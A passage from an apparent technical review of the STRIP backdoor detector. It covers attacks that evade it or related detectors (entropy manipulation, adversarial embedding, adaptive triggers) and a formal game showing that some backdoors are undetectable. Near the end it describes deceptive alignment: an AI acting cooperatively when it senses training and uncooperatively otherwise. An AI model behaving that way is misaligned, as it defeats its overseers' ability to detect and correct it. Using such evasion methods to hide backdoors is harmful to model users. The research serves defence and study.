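Their framework also limits false alarms for any detection score, including STRIP's entropy with the sign reversed. The user scores *n* clean images and sets the threshold *λ* so that the share of clean scores below it is

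$$\hat{F}(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the FRR is then at most *α*. With 1,000 clean images and *δ* = 5%, the square root is about 0.043, so guaranteeing an FRR of 5% requires a threshold above 99.3% of the clean scores. Guaranteeing the 1% rate used in the STRIP paper would take more than 18,000 clean images. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it can't improve the FAR if triggered images have the same entropies as clean ones.

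Like SCAn and TED, both detectors need access to the model's hidden layers. TeCo needs only the predicted class but has to run the model many times on each input.

### What the STRIP authors have written since

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the field shortly before the first of these attacks appeared. Gao and Surya Nepal of the STRIP team helped write it, but Ranasinghe did not. The survey describes STRIP as robust against arbitrary triggers, giving size as the example, and names class-specific triggers as a limitation. It also says that an adversarial example usually needs a new change for each input, while a backdoor can reuse one trigger. The input-aware attack removed that difference within months, and WaNet showed that the claim about arbitrary triggers was too broad.

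Gao later co-wrote *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which found that three well-known backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, can fail under the conditions they were designed for, even without an attack tailored to them. All three inspect the model, not its inputs. Qiu and colleagues call for similar tests of other defences.

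The Beatrix paper, which Derui Wang co-wrote, comes closer to a reply. Ma and colleagues write that STRIP assumes the trigger dominates the image, and that this assumption "no longer holds" for input-specific triggers. They replace the blending test rather than repair it, and their method, unlike STRIP, needs more than the model's output probabilities.

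## Models trained to hide what a detector measures

An attacker who controls the training can get past STRIP without a selective or fragile trigger, by training the model to give normal values for whatever the detector measures. Ranasinghe and colleagues tried this with entropy.

### Entropy manipulation

Gao and colleagues used the large trigger, "trigger c", to train a CIFAR-10 model to give high-entropy predictions on blends of triggered images while still responding to the trigger on unblended images. The attack success rate was 99.95%, compared with 100% for the ordinary backdoor, and accuracy on clean images was 86.61%, compared with 87.34%. The entropies of clean and triggered images now overlapped. If the two distributions were identical, a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images would catch only 1% of triggered ones.

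Gao and colleagues reply that the model itself would look suspicious. The entropies of clean images no longer followed a normal curve, and they were always above 3.0 bits. That is about six standard deviations above the ordinary backdoor's mean of 1.11 bits, and close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32. At 3.0 bits, no class can have a probability above about 35%, so the model's predictions had become uncertain for practically every blend, with or without the trigger. They saw the same pattern on GTSRB.

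This reply works against the attack they built, but it compares the model with other models, whereas STRIP normally compares an input with other inputs to the same model. Elsewhere in the paper, Gao and colleagues say STRIP has an advantage over Neural Cleanse because it needs no reference models, since a user who can train those could perhaps train the real model too. Without any reference, a user might notice near-maximum entropy, but not a smaller shift. Mean entropies differed widely between the datasets in the original tests, so there is no single typical value. The shape of the entropy distribution is also a weak sign, because the later STRIP-ViTA no longer assumes a normal distribution.

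*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) reported an attack on an MNIST model that left the entropies of clean and triggered images nearly identical to each other and to those of the untampered model. Checking clean images for unusual entropies would not expose such an attack. Even a user who had measured the entropies before the tampering would see little change.

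Compared with a backdoor not designed to evade STRIP, the attack had lower accuracy on clean images (97.36% against 99.12%) and a lower success rate (95.16% against 99.97%). A user would probably not reject a model over that loss of accuracy, since the clean MNIST model in the STRIP paper scored 98.62%. The evidence is limited to one easy dataset and a plot of the entropies, but it is enough to narrow the STRIP paper's claim of robustness against entropy manipulation to the version that Ranasinghe and colleagues tested. Costales and colleagues had rejected that version because its entropies were abnormally high.

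### Hiding the backdoor in the latent representation

Tan and Shokri's *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) targets detectors that rely on differences between the latent representations of clean and triggered inputs. Its attack, adversarial embedding, trains the model both to assign triggered images to the target class and to make their representations hard to distinguish from those of clean images.

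Tan and Shokri did not test STRIP. They tested three other defences:

- Spectral signatures removes training images whose representations stand out from the rest of their class.
- Activation clustering splits the representations in each class into two groups and looks for a group of poisoned images.
- Pruning deletes the neurons whose activity differs most between clean and triggered images.

For the spectral test on CIFAR-10, they filtered the training images and then trained a DenseNet, a common type of image network, on the rest. With an ordinary backdoor, the filter missed 37 of 2,241 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time on the retrained model. With adversarial embedding, the filter missed 1,406, and the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time.

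This attack is a concern for anyone who wants to replace STRIP with SCAn, Beatrix or TED, which all analyze latent representations. Tan and Shokri did not test those detectors either, so it is unknown how much the attack would weaken them.

### Whether the attack also evades STRIP

Evasion of STRIP doesn't follow from these results. Let *h*(*x*) be the latent representation of image *x*, let *c* be the part of the network that turns a representation into output probabilities, and let *b*(*x*) be the image after blending. Adversarial embedding makes *h*(*x*) similar for clean and triggered images. STRIP measures the entropy of

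$$c\big(h(b(x))\big)$$

and the training places no constraint on *h*(*b*(*x*)), because blending changes the pixels before they enter the network.

Suppose that the target class is "horse", and that a triggered picture of a dog has exactly the same representation as a clean picture of a horse. STRIP then overlays a picture of a truck on each. The truck obscures much of the clean horse, so the model's prediction becomes uncertain. The dog picture still contains the trigger, and if the trigger is strong enough, the model predicts "horse" with high confidence. STRIP would then flag the input as usual. The extra training might incidentally weaken the trigger on blended images, but this would need to be tested.

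Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, pointed out that nobody knew whether STRIP works against adversarial embedding. They built both into an open platform for running attacks against defences, so the two can be compared directly. Their results with other defences suggest that adversarial embedding's trigger is sturdy. The attack success rate fell by only 0.5 percentage points, from 95.3%, when they averaged the model's predictions over noisy copies of the image. Shrinking the image and enlarging it again had the same effect. STRIP needs a sturdy trigger, but these results are only a hint that it would work, because WaNet's warp survived being photographed and still failed under blending.

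### Tests on later attacks of the same kind

In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested STRIP against two newer attacks by Qi and colleagues that also hide triggered images in the latent representation. Adaptive-Patch uses a patch, and Adaptive-Blend mixes a pattern into the whole image.

Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIP to judge whole models instead of single inputs. They set its threshold using known backdoored models, which a real user wouldn't have, and aimed to flag fewer than 5% of clean models. The table shows the share of backdoored models that STRIP flagged. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

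| Dataset | Ordinary patch | Adaptive-Patch | Ordinary blended pattern | Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.28% | 1.74% | 0.51% | 3.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.93% | 97.31% | 94.81% | 0.98% |
| ImageNette | 16.20% | 0% | 9.76% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 96.62% | 0.34% | 97.71% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.09% | 97.51% | 97.21% | 44.79% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.88% | 74.48% | 98.51% | 0% |

Adaptive-Blend evaded STRIP on almost every dataset, though on MNIST and ImageNette STRIP already missed the ordinary version. Adaptive-Patch evaded STRIP on MNIST and GTSRB but made almost no difference to detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Hiding the latent representation therefore sometimes coincides with evading STRIP but doesn't guarantee it. These results are for whole models, so they don't give the share of triggered inputs that STRIP would let through.

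In a table comparing detectors, Zhang and colleagues give STRIP a cross for adaptive attacks, but their own CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results for Adaptive-Patch contradict this. They also list STRIP as needing poisoned data, although Gao and colleagues set its threshold using only clean images.

Their own detector, BARBIE, resembles STRIP moved into a hidden layer. Instead of blending two images, it mixes two latent representations, *v*<sub>b</sub> from class *b* and *v*<sub>k</sub> from class *k*, and finds how much of the second it takes to change the model's answer:

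$$\text{score}_{b\to k} = \min\{\beta : \text{the model classifies } (1-\beta)\,v_b + \beta\,v_k \text{ as } k\}$$

A high score means that class *b* resists mixing. In a trial on CIFAR-10, triggered images averaged 0.65 with an ordinary patch and 0.35 with Adaptive-Patch, while the two classes shown for a clean model averaged 0.44 and 0.52. The triggered representation was thus less resistant to mixing with Adaptive-Patch than a clean one, and BARBIE therefore treats unusually low scores as suspicious too.

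On the same dataset and type of network, STRIP still flagged 97.31% of Adaptive-Patch models. A detector that blends images can evidently catch a backdoor that is weak when hidden representations are mixed, which fits the argument about adversarial embedding.

BARBIE detected at least 99.6% of the models backdoored with either adaptive attack and flagged at most 5.5% of clean models. Zhang and colleagues then designed two attacks against BARBIE itself. One makes triggered representations resemble clean ones from the target class, and the other scatters the triggered representations. BARBIE detected at least 99.69% of the models backdoored with these two attacks.

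The history of entropy manipulation is a reason to treat these results with caution, because the defence's own authors again designed the attacks. Neither attack trains the model directly on the score that BARBIE computes. DRUPE, an attack from another group, evaded BARBIE more often. It targets encoders, networks that learn general image features without labels, and makes the distribution of triggered inputs match that of clean ones. BARBIE caught 74.44% of DRUPE models on one task and 85.98% on another, while flagging nearly 6% of clean models.

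BARBIE needs no images, clean or triggered, but it needs clean models to establish the normal range of scores. The main tests used about 60 clean models for each dataset, with the same architecture and task as the suspect model. When the clean models were trained on other datasets, average detection ranged from 78.74% to 94.65%. Someone who has paid a supplier to train one model is unlikely to have dozens of trustworthy models to compare it with.

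### A formal game for detecting triggers

Each of these attacks defeats a particular measurement, but they don't show whether a better detector could withstand any attacker who knows how it works. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this question mathematically in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), for a defender who, like a STRIP user, must recognise a trigger at evaluation time. They chose this setting because Goldwasser and three co-authors had proved in 2022 that a defender who examines only the model cannot detect some backdoors. The 2022 result also limits BARBIE and the reply by Ranasinghe and colleagues about odd entropies, because no practical check of the model alone can catch every backdoor.

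The game concerns functions that map a string of *n* bits to 0 or 1, all drawn from some class *F*. It has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance picks the trigger, *x*\*, from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but almost always agrees with *f*:

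$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

The class *F* is *ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker. In STRIP's terms, the probability of winning is 1 − (FRR + FAR)/2, so 99% confidence means the two error rates add up to at most 2%.

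The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger first, they could start with the function that outputs 1 on the trigger, then move the 1 to a random input. Whether the defender received the original function or the backdoored one, it would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so it could only guess.

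The first main theorem gives the best possible confidence for a defender with unlimited computing time. It depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s:

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

The symbol Θ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Reliable detection is possible only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

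In the winning strategy, the defender runs the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs and uses the outputs to predict what the original function would have answered on the input being tested. With about 1/(5*ε) sampled inputs, the chance of including an input whose output the attacker changed is at most one in five. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's actual answer. Unlike STRIP, which perturbs the input and runs it through the same model, this strategy leaves the input unchanged and rebuilds the model from samples.

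When *ε* is at least 1/*d*, the attacker can concentrate the distribution on *d* inputs where each possible pattern of answers matches some function in the class. The attacker can then flip the answer on one of these inputs, and the changed function is as plausible as the original.

The CIFAR-10 network in the STRIP paper had 308,394 parameters. If its VC dimension were of that order, the guarantee would apply only to a backdoor that changed far fewer than three answers in a million. The backdoored model with trigger c was 0.93 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the clean model, so the two disagreed on at least 0.93% of them. An attacker could perhaps make a smaller change, but this one is far too large for the guarantee to apply.

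### What a fast defender can do

The strategy behind the first theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. If a fast algorithm can learn the functions in a class from random examples, a fast defender can also detect backdoors in it. The reverse doesn't hold, because Christiano and colleagues use a shared table of random values to construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

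Detecting a backdoor can be faster than learning the model, as with decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf twenty tests deep receives about one input in a million, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of inputs that deep. If a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one. The trigger is chosen at random, so it rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original and usually reaches one in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and flag any that reaches a deep leaf.

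Under two cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can flip a polynomial-size Boolean circuit's output on a trigger so that no fast defender can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. This class of circuits is broad enough to include any fixed program that runs quickly. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that there is an efficient way to scramble programs so that nobody can quickly tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour.

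Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. That is less reassuring for a STRIP user, because the model's supplier may be an attacker who built it this way deliberately. However, such a model might not look like an ordinary neural network.

### How the game differs from STRIP's setting

The positive theorems assume that the defender in the game has a complete description of the function, while a STRIP user sees only output probabilities. The theorems also assume a random trigger, whereas an attacker facing STRIP chooses the trigger.

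Christiano and colleagues see the same gap in deceptive alignment, the application that interests them most. They study backdoors as an analogy for this possibility, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. The cues for such behaviour need not be random. However, the system's developer has the training data and a record of the training process, which might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model. A STRIP user who has outsourced the training has neither the data nor the record.

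The negative result doesn't transfer directly either. STRIP relies on attackers wanting a pattern they can add to many images, but a trigger in the game is one complete input, which the attacker never has to reuse. If a defender blended that input with another, the backdoored function would probably give its normal answer, and STRIP would detect nothing unusual.
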